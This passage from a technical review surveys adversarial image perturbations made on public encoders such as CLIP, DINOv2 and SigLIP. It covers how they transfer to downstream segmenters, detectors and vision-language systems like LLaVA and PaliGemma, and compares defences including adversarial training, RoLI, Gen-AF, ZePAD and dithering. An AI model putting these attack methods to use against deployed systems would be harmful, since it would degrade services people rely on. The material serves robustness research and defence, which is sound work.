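| SAN, ViT-L | Frozen | 57.7 | 14.4 | 26.2 |
| CAT-Seg, ViT-B/16 | Fine-tuned | 57.4 | 6.6 | 25.2 |
| ZSSeg, ViT-B/16 | Frozen | 46.9 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| ZegFormer, ViT-B/16 | Frozen | 41.3 | 9.1 | 7.6 |
| FC-CLIP, ResNet-50 | Frozen | 51.8 | 8.8 | 6.0 |
| FC-CLIP, ConvNeXt-L | Frozen | 57.0 | 24.8 | 0.9 |
| SED, ConvNeXt-L | Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 26.1 | 10.4 |

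A white-box attack that used SAN's own gradients and training loss reduced its score to 7.1, so attacking the bare encoder did slightly more damage than attacking the whole model. The white-box perturbations also worked poorly on other models, leaving CAT-Seg at 38.8. Arakelyan and colleagues saw the same pattern in classifiers, where attacking the public encoder's features worked better than attacking a surrogate's predictions. An older attack, which makes the encoder's features less varied, left SAN at 49.1 under the same limit on perturbation size, so size alone doesn't explain the damage.

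The detectors also scored much worse under attack. With perturbations made on ConvNeXt-L, they kept on average 29% of their clean score on classes from their training data and 14% on new classes. With ViT-B/16 perturbations, they kept about 37% and 20%. Hu and colleagues suggest that detectors depend more on CLIP's pretrained features to recognise classes they haven't trained on.

Some of the six detectors may not contain CLIP's image encoder, though. The published version of Detic, for example, uses CLIP's text encoder to represent the class names but processes the image with a separate ResNet-50. The paper lists Detic's encoder as a ViT-B/16, but the ConvNeXt-L perturbations hurt it more, which would be expected if it used a convolutional network. If it did, Detic's losses show how far the attack transfers between networks, but they aren't evidence that Detic inherited a weakness from CLIP's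 image encoder.

The attacks reduced performance least on question answering. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 54.1% to 37.6%, and OpenFlamingo's from 31.9% to 20.8%. Hu and colleagues think that such systems can often guess the answer from the wording of the question. This fits the results of Pulfer and colleagues, who attacked the SigLIP encoder inside PaliGemma. PaliGemma's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions and from 76.9% to 41.6% on questions with more varied answers. Guessing gets about half of the yes-or-no questions right. Measured from that 50%, PaliGemma lost 43% of its advantage over guessing, close to the 46% it lost on the more varied questions.

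### Shared weights or shared pretraining?

A perturbation made on one CLIP encoder might fool a system built on another because the two encoders have the same weights, or because similar training gave them similar weaknesses. A defender could avoid the first problem, but not the second, by using an encoder whose weights are private.

The FC-CLIP results show that attacks work better when the surrogate closely matches the target. The ConvNeXt-L version of FC-CLIP scored 24.8 when the perturbations came from ViT-B/16, but only 0.9 when they came from the matching architecture. Of the 17 segmentation models, 15 scored lower when attacked with the surrogate from their own broad family (transformer or convolutional). Even the less effective surrogate, however, cut the score by more than half for 13 of the 17.

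ZSSeg and ZegFormer are the two exceptions. Both use a ViT-B/16, but the ConvNeXt-L perturbations hurt them more. Hu and colleagues attribute transfer between architectures to fragile features that the encoders share because of their common pretraining. A simpler explanation for these two models may be that the ConvNeXt-L perturbations did much of their damage in a separate convolutional network, which the published versions of both models use to propose regions for CLIP to classify.

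Models with the same architecture don't necessarily have the same weights, either. The paper's ablations label both surrogates as trained on LAION, an open collection of captioned web pictures. Most of the segmentation models with a ViT-B/16 were released with OpenAI's original CLIP weights, which were trained on different data. The near-total failure of SAN and CAT-Seg may therefore reflect transfer between two separately trained encoders.

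To test the role of pretraining, Hu and colleagues repeated the attack using surrogates with the same two architectures but trained to classify ImageNet pictures. Together with the main results, these tests cover every combination of matching and mismatched architecture and pretraining. The scores below are for COCO-Stuff, another segmentation dataset.

| What the surrogate has in common with the target's encoder | CAT-Seg, ViT-B/16 | FC-CLIP, ConvNeXt-L |
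|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.2 | 63.2 |
| Neither architecture nor type of pretraining | 35.7 | 52.4 |
| Architecture only | 24.4 | 40.4 |
| Type of pretraining only | 23.3 | 34.4 |
| Both | 4.2 | 0.6 |

Matching the target's architecture and matching its pretraining each help the attacker by a similar amount, and when both match, the target keeps almost no accuracy. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of CLIP's training objective from that of its data, because the CLIP and ImageNet surrogates differ in both.

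The study also includes a CLIP ConvNeXt-L that was further fine-tuned on ImageNet. Perturbations made on this encoder reduced FC-CLIP's score to 1.6, almost as low as those made on the original. In this case, fine-tuning on more than a million images barely weakened transfer between the two encoders. However, Pulfer and colleagues tested a weaker attack in the other direction, from the public encoder to the fine-tuned one, and full fine-tuning on ImageNet removed most of its effect.

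The clearest evidence for the role of shared weights comes from an ablation that Hu and colleagues ran for another purpose. They removed the random resizing and attacked the same models again with ConvNeXt-L perturbations.

| Target | Clean | With resizing | Without resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC-CLIP, ConvNeXt-L (frozen) | 63.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| SED, ConvNeXt-L (fine-tuned) | 49.6 | 5.7 | 35.4 |
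| FC-CLIP, ResNet-50 (frozen) | 54.9 | 5.3 | 27.4 |
| CAT-Seg, ViT-B/16 (fine-tuned) | 46.2 | 23.3 | 40.8 |

Only the frozen ConvNeXt-L is as vulnerable without resizing as with it. It very likely has exactly the surrogate's weights, so the perturbation doesn't need to generalise. SED has the same architecture but keeps most of its score without resizing, presumably because fine-tuning changed its encoder. It may also process images at a different size, which would have a similar effect. The corresponding figures for the ViT-B/16 surrogate are less reliable because six of the seven scores are identical to those for an attack on the last layer alone, probably due to a copying mistake.

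Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, used CLIP's ViT-B/16 to perturb pictures and tested whether image-text models could still find the right captions. With perturbations of at most two brightness steps, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on the same encoder but only 6.4% of the time on CLIP's ResNet-101. Sharing CLIP's training gave the attacker almost no benefit here, since the attack also succeeded 5.5% of the time on TCL and 2.4% on ALBEF, two image-text models from outside the CLIP family.

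These results are compatible if the benefit of shared pretraining depends on the attack. Simple attacks work when the weights are the same, but the attacker needs a method that generalises across encoders if only the pretraining is similar. Random resizing is one technique that helps.

### Universal patches and patterns

*AdvCLIP* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains a generator to make one patch for all pictures, whereas the attacks above compute a new perturbation for each picture. The patch has the same size and position as AdvEncoder's. The paper assumes that the victim leaves CLIP unchanged and trains only a linear layer on top, either to classify pictures or to match them with text.

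The generator trains on captioned pictures. One part of its loss moves the features of a patched picture away from those of the clean picture and the caption. This did not work well on its own. A patch could move the features of every picture in the same direction, which would leave pictures of dogs close to other pictures of dogs. A second part of the loss therefore changes how close the pictures' features are to each other. For each pair of pictures in a batch, it estimates the probability that they are neighbours from the distance between their features, and pushes that probability away from its value for the clean pictures.

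A patch trained on the photo collection NUS-WIDE lowered classification accuracy by an average of 60 percentage points across five CLIP encoders and eight datasets. The choice of training data can make a large difference. On a ViT-B/16 classifier for the ten object classes in STL10, the NUS-WIDE patch lowered accuracy by 95.6 points, while a patch trained on another collection, XmediaNet, lowered it by only 20.9 points.

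Ban and Dong reported 93.6% error for their universal pattern, PAP, on models fine-tuned from a CLIP ResNet-50. When Zhou and colleagues used PAP against text-matching models on a frozen CLIP ResNet-50, it lowered scores by at most 5.6 points, while their own patch, AdvCLIP, lowered them by 44 to 67 points. The tasks are different, but PAP's much smaller effect here adds to the suspicion that Ban and Dong's CLIP models were poor classifiers before any attack. Part of AdvCLIP's advantage comes from being a patch, which can replace pixels completely. An older kind of adversarial patch lowered the same scores by 9 to 30 points.

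AdvCLIP assumes that the attacker has the victim's encoder. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) removed this assumption in *X-Transfer Attacks*. They made universal perturbations using sets of 16, 32 or 64 public CLIP encoders, then tested them on nine CLIP encoders outside those sets. The study is a useful control because the attacker's encoders and the target encoders share a type of pretraining but no weights.

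The perturbation lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed pictures' final feature vectors, averaged over several encoders. Using all 64 encoders at every step would be slow, so the attack uses only the few with the highest values of

$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}.$$

$R_i$ is a running average of the similarity for encoder $i$, $n_i$ is the number of times the attack has used that encoder, and $n$ is the total number of selections so far. The first term favours encoders that the pattern has not yet fooled, and the second favours encoders that the attack has rarely used.

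Huang and colleagues tested zero-shot classification, which uses no trained head: CLIP picks the class whose short text is closest to the picture. The table gives the share of clean accuracy lost under an attack budget of 12 brightness steps.

| Encoders available to the attacker | Average over eight datasets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 31.2% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 56.0% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 62.8% |
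| 64 | 75.6% | 63.4% |

Even one unrelated CLIP encoder helps the attacker considerably. Adding more helps further, but most of that gain comes from the first 16. The paper credits much of the attack's success to its rule for choosing encoders, but choosing at random from the 16 gave a success rate of 66.9%, only 2.3 points lower than with the rule, so the variety of encoders seems to matter more.

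Many of the patterns look like buildings mixed with fragments of text, while those made on encoders trained on satellite pictures look like satellite pictures. Computing the perturbation on pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, instead of ImageNet had little effect on the patterns or their success. This suggests that the encoder's pretraining data helps determine which patterns fool it.

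The same perturbations also worked on four systems that combine an image encoder with a language model. The attacker again had no access to the targets' encoders. The table shows the share of the clean score lost with the 64-encoder pattern.

| System | Image encoder | Captions (COCO) | Questions (OK-VQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 53.3% | 28.3% |
| LLaVA | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 29.6% | 31.5% |
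| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 64.1% | 53.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 28.6% | 17.6% |

Systems with the same image encoder can differ greatly in how much the adversarial pattern harms them. BLIP-2 lost more than twice as much of its captioning score as MiniGPT-4, and OpenFlamingo lost nearly twice as much as LLaVA. The parts after the encoder evidently affect how much of the disturbance reaches the answer, although BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 also process images at different sizes.

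Huang and colleagues also retested AdvCLIP on their nine encoders, and its patterns removed only about 3% of the clean accuracy. Poor transfer between CLIP encoders may not fully explain this, because one of the nine, OpenAI's ViT-B/16, was also the source of one of the AdvCLIP patterns. The average loss on CIFAR-10 with that pattern was 0.9%, so the loss on any single encoder should be at most about 8%. In the AdvCLIP paper, a CIFAR-10 classifier on the same ViT-B/16 lost 83 points. Either Huang and colleagues left this encoder out of the average or the two tests differ in some important way, perhaps in how they applied the patch.

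### A detector fine-tuned from CLIP

Most of the systems that lost nearly all their performance had frozen or only lightly adapted encoders. In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested DenseCLIP, a version of CLIP's ResNet-50 fine-tuned for object detection. They ran ordinary PGD with a budget of 8 brightness steps on one model and tested the perturbed pictures on both. CLIP's score is the percentage of pictures for which it ranks a correct caption first, and DenseCLIP's is mean average precision, a standard detection score.

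| Model used to make the perturbations | CLIP, finding captions | DenseCLIP, detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 24.0 |
| CLIP | 0.1 | 20.3 |
| DenseCLIP | 42.1 | 0.0 |

Each model failed completely against perturbations made on it but was only slightly affected by those made on the other. Two older attacks designed for CLIP were not much more effective, leaving DenseCLIP at 20.4 and 18.8. An attacker with access only to the public encoder would have achieved little in this test.

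Fine-tuning for detection may appear to protect a model only because the attacks were too weak. PGD took ten steps on CLIP's output, while PRM takes 250 steps on every layer and resizes the picture as it goes. Hu and colleagues' attack also did limited damage to SED, which has a fine-tuned encoder, without resizing, but with resizing it reduced SED's score by almost nine tenths. Testing PRM on DenseCLIP would be the most direct way to settle the question, but nobody seems to have done it.

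Liu and colleagues then tried to make one perturbation that fools both models. Adding the two losses reduced DenseCLIP's score to zero, but CLIP's only to 39.1. The two models' gradients often pointed in different directions, and DenseCLIP's dominated. This is some evidence that the fine-tuned encoder responds differently to small pixel changes, although the two losses also measure different things.

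MT-AdvCLIP attacks the models one after the other, using 6 of the 8 brightness steps on DenseCLIP and the other 2 on CLIP. This lowers the detection score by 78.8% and the caption score by 99.5%, though another table in the paper gives 89.8% for detection with what appear to be the same settings. These results are weak evidence of the danger of a public encoder, because the attacker also needs the weights of the fine-tuned detector.

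### DINOv2, SigLIP and attacks on attention

Attacks on the features of a frozen DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions, also affect several tasks. The table gives Pulfer and colleagues' results for a small DINOv2 encoder with separate heads for classification and segmentation, measured by accuracy and overlap score respectively.

| Attack | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
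| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Features of the summary token | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Features of the patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| Through the classification head | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Through the segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 |

Disturbing the patch tokens damaged each task almost as much as an attack through that task's own head. Attacking the summary token alone was less effective, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments on CLIP.

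Attacks on captioning models do more damage when the attacked encoder matches the model's own. PaliGemma's score on CIDEr, a standard measure of how closely captions resemble human ones, fell by 88% when Pulfer and colleagues attacked its own SigLIP encoder. LLaVA's score fell by 47%, from 106.9 to 57.0, when Hu and colleagues used two surrogate encoders, neither of which matched LLaVA's. The PaliGemma attack also changed pixels less. Even when pixel values typically changed by only about 1.4 brightness steps, PaliGemma lost 75% of its score. However, PaliGemma's developers had trained the SigLIP encoder further along with the language model, so this isn't a test of what an attacker could do with the original SigLIP.

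Silva and colleagues attacked a different part of the encoder. In a transformer, each token's new vector is a weighted sum of information from all the tokens, and the weights are called attention. Their attack lowers

$$\sum_{h}\sum_{r,c} A_{h,r,c}\,A'_{h,r,c},$$

where $A_{h,r,c}$ is the attention that patch $r$ pays to patch $c$ in the clean picture, $A'_{h,r,c}$ is the same quantity in the perturbed picture, and $h$ runs over the parallel sets of attention weights in the last layer. The sum is large when both pictures have high attention in the same places, so lowering it shifts attention to patches that received little before. A second term pushes the encoder's features away from their clean values. The paper's formula would actually bring them closer, but this must be a sign error, since the text describes the opposite.

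Limited to changes of 8 brightness steps, the combined attack lowered the segmentation score of a model built on the small DINOv2 encoder from 42.0 to 0.8, about as low as an attack that used the segmentation model's own output. It was less effective on depth estimation, where it raised the average error from 0.49 to 1.46, while an attack that used the depth model's output raised it to 2.60. The attention term accounted for most of the effect in both tasks. In image-text retrieval, changing the features was more effective than changing the attention, plausibly because retrieval uses a single vector for the whole image.

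The attack's most striking result is on captioning, where perturbations made on CLIP's ViT-L lowered BLIP-2's CIDEr score from 129.1 to 7.2. But the paper names two versions of BLIP-2, one with a ViT-L encoder and one with a larger EVA-CLIP encoder. If Silva and colleagues tested the first, the attacker had the target's own encoder, and BLIP-2's near-total failure is unsurprising. If they tested the second, this would be by far the strongest transfer between different encoders in any of these captioning experiments, and hard to reconcile with the same attack's 6.4% success rate on CLIP's ResNet-101.

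## Can the inherited weakness be reduced?

To reduce the inherited vulnerability, the publisher can train the encoder to resist perturbations, the person who fine-tunes it can train the downstream model on perturbed images, and the operator of the finished model can filter its input images. Each approach has lowered attack success rates in published tests. Most of those tests did not include an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it, and many earlier defences against adversarial examples failed once attackers did that.

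### Publishing a robust encoder

The main way to make an encoder robust is adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed images:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

For each batch of images, the publisher runs PGD against the current weights $\theta$ to find perturbations that raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed images. With seven PGD steps, every update needs seven extra passes through the network, so training takes about eight times as much computation. The publisher has to do this only once for all users. The resulting encoder's features move less under attack, so by the theorem of Nern and colleagues, predictions with a given margin are safer.

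Zheng and colleagues attacked models fine-tuned from XCiT, a vision transformer that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with a budget of 8 brightness steps. The attacker had the robust encoder's weights. Every attack succeeded less than 30% of the time after full fine-tuning and less than 45% after LoRA. Their strongest attack had averaged more than 93% on ordinary encoders, though those had a different design, which may explain part of the gap. Full fine-tuning and LoRA gave similar clean accuracy on the robust encoder, but the success rate was almost 10 points higher with LoRA.

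Ban and Dong found much less protection. They adversarially trained a SimCLR ResNet-50, used it to make their universal pattern, and tested the pattern on models for ten downstream tasks. They also tried adversarial training during fine-tuning. The table gives the pattern's average success rate for each combination.

| Encoder | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.8% | 30.0% |
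| Robust | 68.9% | 31.6% |

Robust pretraining alone lowered the rate by only 9 points, and five of the eight older attacks succeeded more often than on the ordinary encoder. Adversarial fine-tuning lowered the rate to about 30% with either encoder. Part of that 30% must be mistakes the models would make without an attack. Ban and Dong don't give this clean error for the defended models, but models in the top right cell had 22% error under the weakest attack, so their clean error is probably no higher than that. The clean error without any defence was 13.6%.

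The two studies differ in too many ways to show why one robust encoder protected its downstream models so much better than the other. XCiT was trained with labels and the ResNet-50 with contrastive learning, and the attacks had different budgets. In their work on AdvEncoder, Zhou and colleagues also consider the case where a publisher trains the encoder adversarially. They conclude from tests of four defences that pretrained encoders need new defences.

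### What fine-tuning keeps of a robust encoder

In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned robust ImageNet encoders in six ways and studied how much robustness remained. They attacked each fine-tuned model using its own gradients, changing each pixel value by at most 8 brightness steps.

After ordinary fine-tuning on Caltech256, a dataset of 256 object categories, linear probes were at least 20 points more accurate under attack than any other kind of model, with similar clean accuracy. Hua and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with adversarial training. With a Swin transformer, accuracy under attack rose from about 47% to 54.5% for the linear probe, from about 12% to 53.1% for a method that trains extra input tokens, and from about 0.5% to 49.1% for full fine-tuning. The starting accuracies are calculated from the reported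 shares of final robustness that came from adversarial training, which were 13%, 78% and 99% respectively.

Freezing an encoder preserves its weakness or robustness, so this result is consistent with those for ordinary encoders, where linear probes were the easiest models to attack.

Freezing also preserves any weaknesses left in a robust encoder, which may be why LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on XCiT. Full fine-tuning can create new weaknesses that an attacker can exploit with the finished model's gradients but has no direct way to find with only the public encoder. This could explain why full fine-tuning removed nearly all white-box robustness on Caltech256 while most transferred attacks on XCiT models still failed. Running white-box and transferred attacks on the same models would test this explanation.

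A frozen encoder is also robust only up to roughly the perturbation size its publisher trained for, which was 4 brightness steps for the Swin encoder. On photographs of dog breeds, an adversarially trained linear probe was 73.5% accurate under AutoAttack at 4 steps and 30.9% at 8. A model with adapters was less accurate at 4 steps (68.5%) but more accurate at 8 (36.3%).

Hua and colleagues propose Robust Linear Initialization (RoLI) to combine the advantages of linear probing and full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning normally starts with a random head, so the early updates can damage good features before the head has learned to use them. In RoLI, the user first freezes the robust encoder and trains only the head on perturbed images, then starts adversarial fine-tuning of the whole model, or of small added modules, from that head. The table gives a Swin transformer's accuracy on clean images, then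 under white-box PGD. All three methods use adversarial training.

| Dataset | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning, random head | Full fine-tuning, RoLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.2% → 37.3% | 93.0% → 59.1% | 94.2% → 60.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.7% → 25.5% | 74.4% → 35.6% | 76.3% → 37.4% |
| Caltech256 | 81.8% → 54.5% | 77.4% → 49.1% | 83.8% → 55.4% |
| Birds | 69.9% → 24.6% | 70.8% → 31.6% | 74.3% → 32.0% |
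| Dog breeds | 91.6% → 45.5% | 65.9% → 24.8% | 91.6% → 45.6% |

RoLI improved full fine-tuning on every dataset, by an average of 7.7 points on clean images and 6.2 under attack. Most of the gain under attack comes from the dog-breed dataset. There, the RoLI model has the same clean accuracy as the linear probe to two decimal places and the same AutoAttack accuracy at both budgets. Training the rest of the network seems to have changed almost nothing, so the gain on this dataset comes from linear probing. Without this dataset, the average gains are 3.2 points on clean images and 2.6 under attack. RoLI helped adapters, LoRA and bias tuning less, raising their average accuracy under attack by 0.5 to 2.2 points.

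The attacker in these tests has the defended model's weights, which is a harder test than most other defences here have faced. RoLI requires two rounds of adversarial training. A version that needs less computation trains the first head on clean images, and on Caltech256 it reached 52.9% accuracy under attack, keeping more than half of RoLI's gain over a randomly initialised head. Ban and Dong's ordinary full fine-tuning of an MAE transformer reached clean accuracies of 98.1% on CIFAR-10, 88.0% on CIFAR-100 and 82.3% on the same bird dataset. These are 4 to 12 points above RoLI, but the encoders differ, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much clean accuracy RoLI loses.

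Users can also find out with little compute whether linear probing suits their task. Across 51 models, when an ordinary linear probe matched full fine-tuning on clean images, an adversarially trained linear probe tended to match or beat full fine-tuning under attack (correlation about 0.90).

Adversarial fine-tuning doesn't make up for starting with an ordinary encoder. From ordinary encoders, every parameter-efficient method stayed below 20% accuracy under attack on Caltech256, and linear probing stayed below 5% on both Caltech256 and CIFAR-10. Full fine-tuning did best, but it did worse than when it started from a robust encoder. CLIP was no better a starting point than an ordinary ImageNet encoder, despite its much larger training set. A smaller robust encoder gave better white-box robustness.

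### Training on transferred attacks

A user who has only an ordinary encoder can still prepare for attacks on it by fine-tuning on perturbed images. Zheng and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10 models, perturbing the images with either their own sample-wise attack, DTA, or Ban and Dong's universal pattern, PAP. They trained with a budget of 4 brightness steps and tested with 10.

| Encoder | Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under DTA | Accuracy under PAP |
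|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | DTA | 90.5% | 87.8% | 90.5% |
| AugReg | PAP | 97.7% | 26.3% | 97.9% |
| DINO | DTA | 89.1% | 88.1% | 89.7% |
| DINO | PAP | 98.3% | 24.4% | 98.4% |
| MAE | DTA | 96.4% | 94.5% | 93.8% |
| MAE | PAP | 96.5% | 96.3% | 97.1% |

Training on DTA, the stronger attack, protected the AugReg and DINO models from both attacks, but their clean accuracy was 7 to 9 points lower than with training on PAP. Training on PAP gave almost perfect protection against PAP and very little against DTA. It didn't help the DINO model against DTA at all (the undefended model was 25.2% accurate), though a defender who tested only against PAP would have thought the PAP-trained model safe.

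For MAE, examples from either DTA or PAP worked as training data. MAE is most vulnerable in its early layers, so the two attacks probably exploit much the same weakness there.

This approach can take little compute, because the public encoder doesn't change and the user could compute the perturbed images once. But both test attacks were made using the original public encoder. An attacker who knew about the defence could fine-tune a surrogate in the same way and use that instead, and these results don't show how well the models would withstand such an attack.

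### Two-stage fine-tuning

In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) first tried simpler defences on a traffic-sign task. Adversarially training only the head lowered clean accuracy, and the AdvEncoder and PAP attacks still changed more than half of the predictions on average. Adversarial linear probing gave similarly poor results on ordinary encoders. Removing weights from the encoder barely weakened the attacks until at least 60% of the weights were gone, and by then clean accuracy had dropped by nearly 30 points. Distillation, which trains a new encoder to imitate the public one, also left average attack success rates above 50%.

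Their own method, Gen-AF, has two stages. In the first, the user trains the whole model on images perturbed with PGD, using a learning rate 50 times smaller for the encoder than for the head. The loss is the usual classification loss plus $\lambda = 20$ times a penalty:

$$L_{\text{gr}} = \sum_{i,j}\left[W^{c}_{ij}\log\frac{W^{c}_{ij}}{W^{a}_{ij}} + (1-W^{c}_{ij})\log\frac{1-W^{c}_{ij}}{1-W^{a}_{ij}}\right]$$

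Here $W^c_{ij}$ is the distance between the features of clean images $i$ and $j$, relative to the distances from $i$ to the other images, and $W^a_{ij}$ is the same quantity for the perturbed images. The penalty is zero when perturbing the images leaves their relative distances unchanged. It is meant to preserve what the encoder learned in pretraining, but it compares clean and perturbed features from the same network and doesn't use the public encoder. The small learning rate probably does more to preserve that knowledge. When Zhou and colleagues used a single learning rate for the whole model, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both stayed below 40%.

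The second stage recovers clean accuracy. The user slightly changes the weights of one layer at a time and measures how much the loss on perturbed images can rise. A small rise means the layer contributes little to robustness. The user then freezes all but the 20% of layers that contribute least and trains those on clean images.

The tests covered ten pretraining methods and six downstream datasets, with every attack limited to 10 brightness steps. Averaging the published results gives:

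| Pretraining data | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, Gen-AF | Gen-AF under AdvEncoder | Gen-AF under PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.4% | 87.2% | 78.4% | 75.0% |
| ImageNet | 71.8% | 81.1% | 70.7% | 73.1% |

Some failures don't show up in the averages. A classifier for 20 ImageNet classes with an NNCLR encoder was 84.4% accurate on clean images but 14.2% accurate under PAP.

Gen-AF's apparent improvement in clean accuracy may come from comparing it with poorly trained ordinary models. Ordinary training from a SimCLR encoder pretrained on ImageNet reached only 62.8% on STL10, while Ban and Dong's larger SimCLR network reached 97.0%. Even so, with CIFAR-10 encoders, Gen-AF lowered average clean accuracy on three of the six tasks: from 93.1% to 85.5% on CIFAR-10, from 93.0% to 86.4% on house numbers and from 82.4% to 78.8% on STL10.

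On STL10, Gen-AF raised clean accuracy from 62.8% to 68.7% with a SimCLR encoder pretrained on ImageNet and left it at about 82% with one pretrained on CIFAR-10. Lei and colleagues report that Gen-AF lowers accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%, but those two figures come from different encoders.

Gen-AF took 21 seconds per training epoch, compared with 61 for TRADES, a standard adversarial training method. The published Gen-AF algorithm computes the perturbed images once, before training begins, which may explain the difference. Ordinary adversarial training recomputes them as the weights change. A model can learn to classify a fixed set of perturbed images without resisting new ones made for its current weights, so a white-box test would be especially informative. The reported attacks used only public encoders, not the defended model or a surrogate trained with Gen-AF.

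### Combining several encoders

ZePAD, a "zero-sacrifice" defence that Lei and colleagues published in February 2026, uses three encoders instead of one. The user adversarially fine-tunes two public encoders that were pretrained with different methods, and trains the third from scratch on clean local images. An attacker can't download the third encoder, and a perturbation made on one public encoder may not work on the other.

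Each encoder has its own head, and the final prediction is a weighted average of the three outputs. If $m_i$ is the highest class probability from head $i$, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{c_i}{c_1+c_2+c_3}, \qquad c_i = m_i\,e^{3(m_i-0.5)}.$$

For example, if the highest probabilities are 0.95, 0.6 and 0.4, the weights are about 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06. The idea is that the locally trained encoder will be most confident on clean images and the adversarially trained ones on perturbed images. The weighting adds little in practice. In a test on five encoders, it gave 77.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 75.8% for a plain average of the outputs.

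The table shows results for encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, averaged over eleven pretraining methods. The attack is AdvEncoder with a budget of 10 brightness steps. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

| Downstream task | One ordinary encoder | ZePAD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% → 22.4% | 93.6% → 78.3% |
| STL10 | 82.6% → 52.0% | 82.5% → 73.1% |
| Ten animals | 88.5% → 54.2% | 98.1% → 88.5% |
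| Traffic signs | 79.2% → 17.2% | 94.5% → 74.9% |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 63.1% → 33.2% | 73.4% → 62.5% |
| House numbers | 66.4% → 13.1% | 94.6% → 87.0% |

ZePAD greatly improved accuracy under attack, but some of its gains on unattacked images come from a weak baseline. On house numbers, its accuracy on unattacked images was 28 points above that baseline. Ordinary training in the Gen-AF study, with ten of the same pretraining methods, averaged 93.0% on that task, less than 2 points below ZePAD. On traffic signs, ordinary training in the Gen-AF study averaged 94.9%, slightly above ZePAD.

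Using several encoders helps even without adversarial training. On the animal pictures, a single DINO encoder was 35.5% accurate under attack. Three encoders with no adversarial training reached 59.4%, and the full method reached 74.7%. The attacker used only one of the three encoders to make the perturbation.

Lei and colleagues also tested an attacker who has both public encoders, and ZePAD's average accuracy under attack stayed at about 77%. They call this a white-box test, but the attacker has neither the fine-tuned weights nor the local encoder. A better-informed attacker could build a similar three-encoder system and attack it as a whole. Larger perturbations also weakened the defence, and raising the budget from 10 to 16 brightness steps cut average accuracy across five encoders on CIFAR-10 from 79.5% to 57.8%.

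Classifying an image with ZePAD took about a third longer than with one encoder and used 2.3 times as much memory. Training includes two rounds of adversarial fine-tuning and a third encoder. Users can reuse the adversarially tuned encoders for new tasks instead of repeating the fine-tuning, but this reduces robustness. Encoders tuned on CIFAR-10 gave 59.5% accuracy under attack on house numbers, compared with 87.0% for encoders tuned on that task, and clean accuracy was 77.1% instead of 94.6%.

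ZePAD can also flag suspicious images by checking whether the adversarially trained encoders are clearly more confident than the local encoder. Average detection accuracy ranged from 82.5% on CIFAR-10 to 63.9% on images of house numbers, so the flag is not reliable enough to use alone.

### Filtering images before they reach the model

An operator can add a filter without retraining anything, which is useful when the encoder is part of a larger system. *Dithering Defense*, published in May 2026, tests Floyd-Steinberg dithering, a method from the early days of digital printing. It rounds each colour value to one of a few levels and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels. With three levels (0, 0.5 and 1), a value of 0.6 becomes 0.5, and the leftover 0.1 makes the neighbours slightly brighter. Small areas keep roughly the right average colour, but the fine pattern of pixel values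 changes a lot. The operator can then blur the image to smooth out the speckle that dithering causes.

The attacks were limited to 3 brightness steps, less than a fortieth of the gap between two of the three levels. The strongest attack, SIA, averages gradients over randomly resized, rotated and otherwise altered copies of the image so that the perturbation still works after processing. The table gives the small DINOv2 encoder's scores on clean images, then under SIA.

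| Filter | Classification | Segmentation | Image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 → 0.4 | 79.3 → 21.3 | 84.5 → 0.6 |
| JPEG compression | 94.6 → 2.8 | 78.6 → 25.6 | 84.6 → 12.8 |
| Blur alone | 90.8 → 69.7 | 71.2 → 57.5 | 82.1 → 75.1 |
| Three-level dithering and blur | 90.8 → 79.6 | 72.1 → 64.6 | 77.1 → 71.7 |
| Strong denoising with a diffusion model | 80.6 → 79.4 | 61.3 → 61.5 | 62.0 → 58.2 |

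Blurring provides most of the protection. Dithering adds about 10 points to classification under attack and 7 to segmentation, but makes retrieval slightly worse. Together, blurring and dithering lower scores on clean images by 4 to 7 points. The drop was much smaller for a larger DINOv2 encoder with 300 million parameters. With dithering alone, its retrieval score was 88.6 on clean images and 88.9 under SIA, compared with 88.9 and 1.6 without a filter.

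On PaliGemma, combining three-level dithering with blur gave practically the same results as blur alone. Dithering alone did slightly better. It raised a caption-quality score under SIA from 5.8 to 16.8, but lowered it on clean images from 24.9 to 19.3. Accuracy on questions with varied answers rose from 32.7% to 62.2% under attack and fell from 77.1% to 69.2% on clean images.

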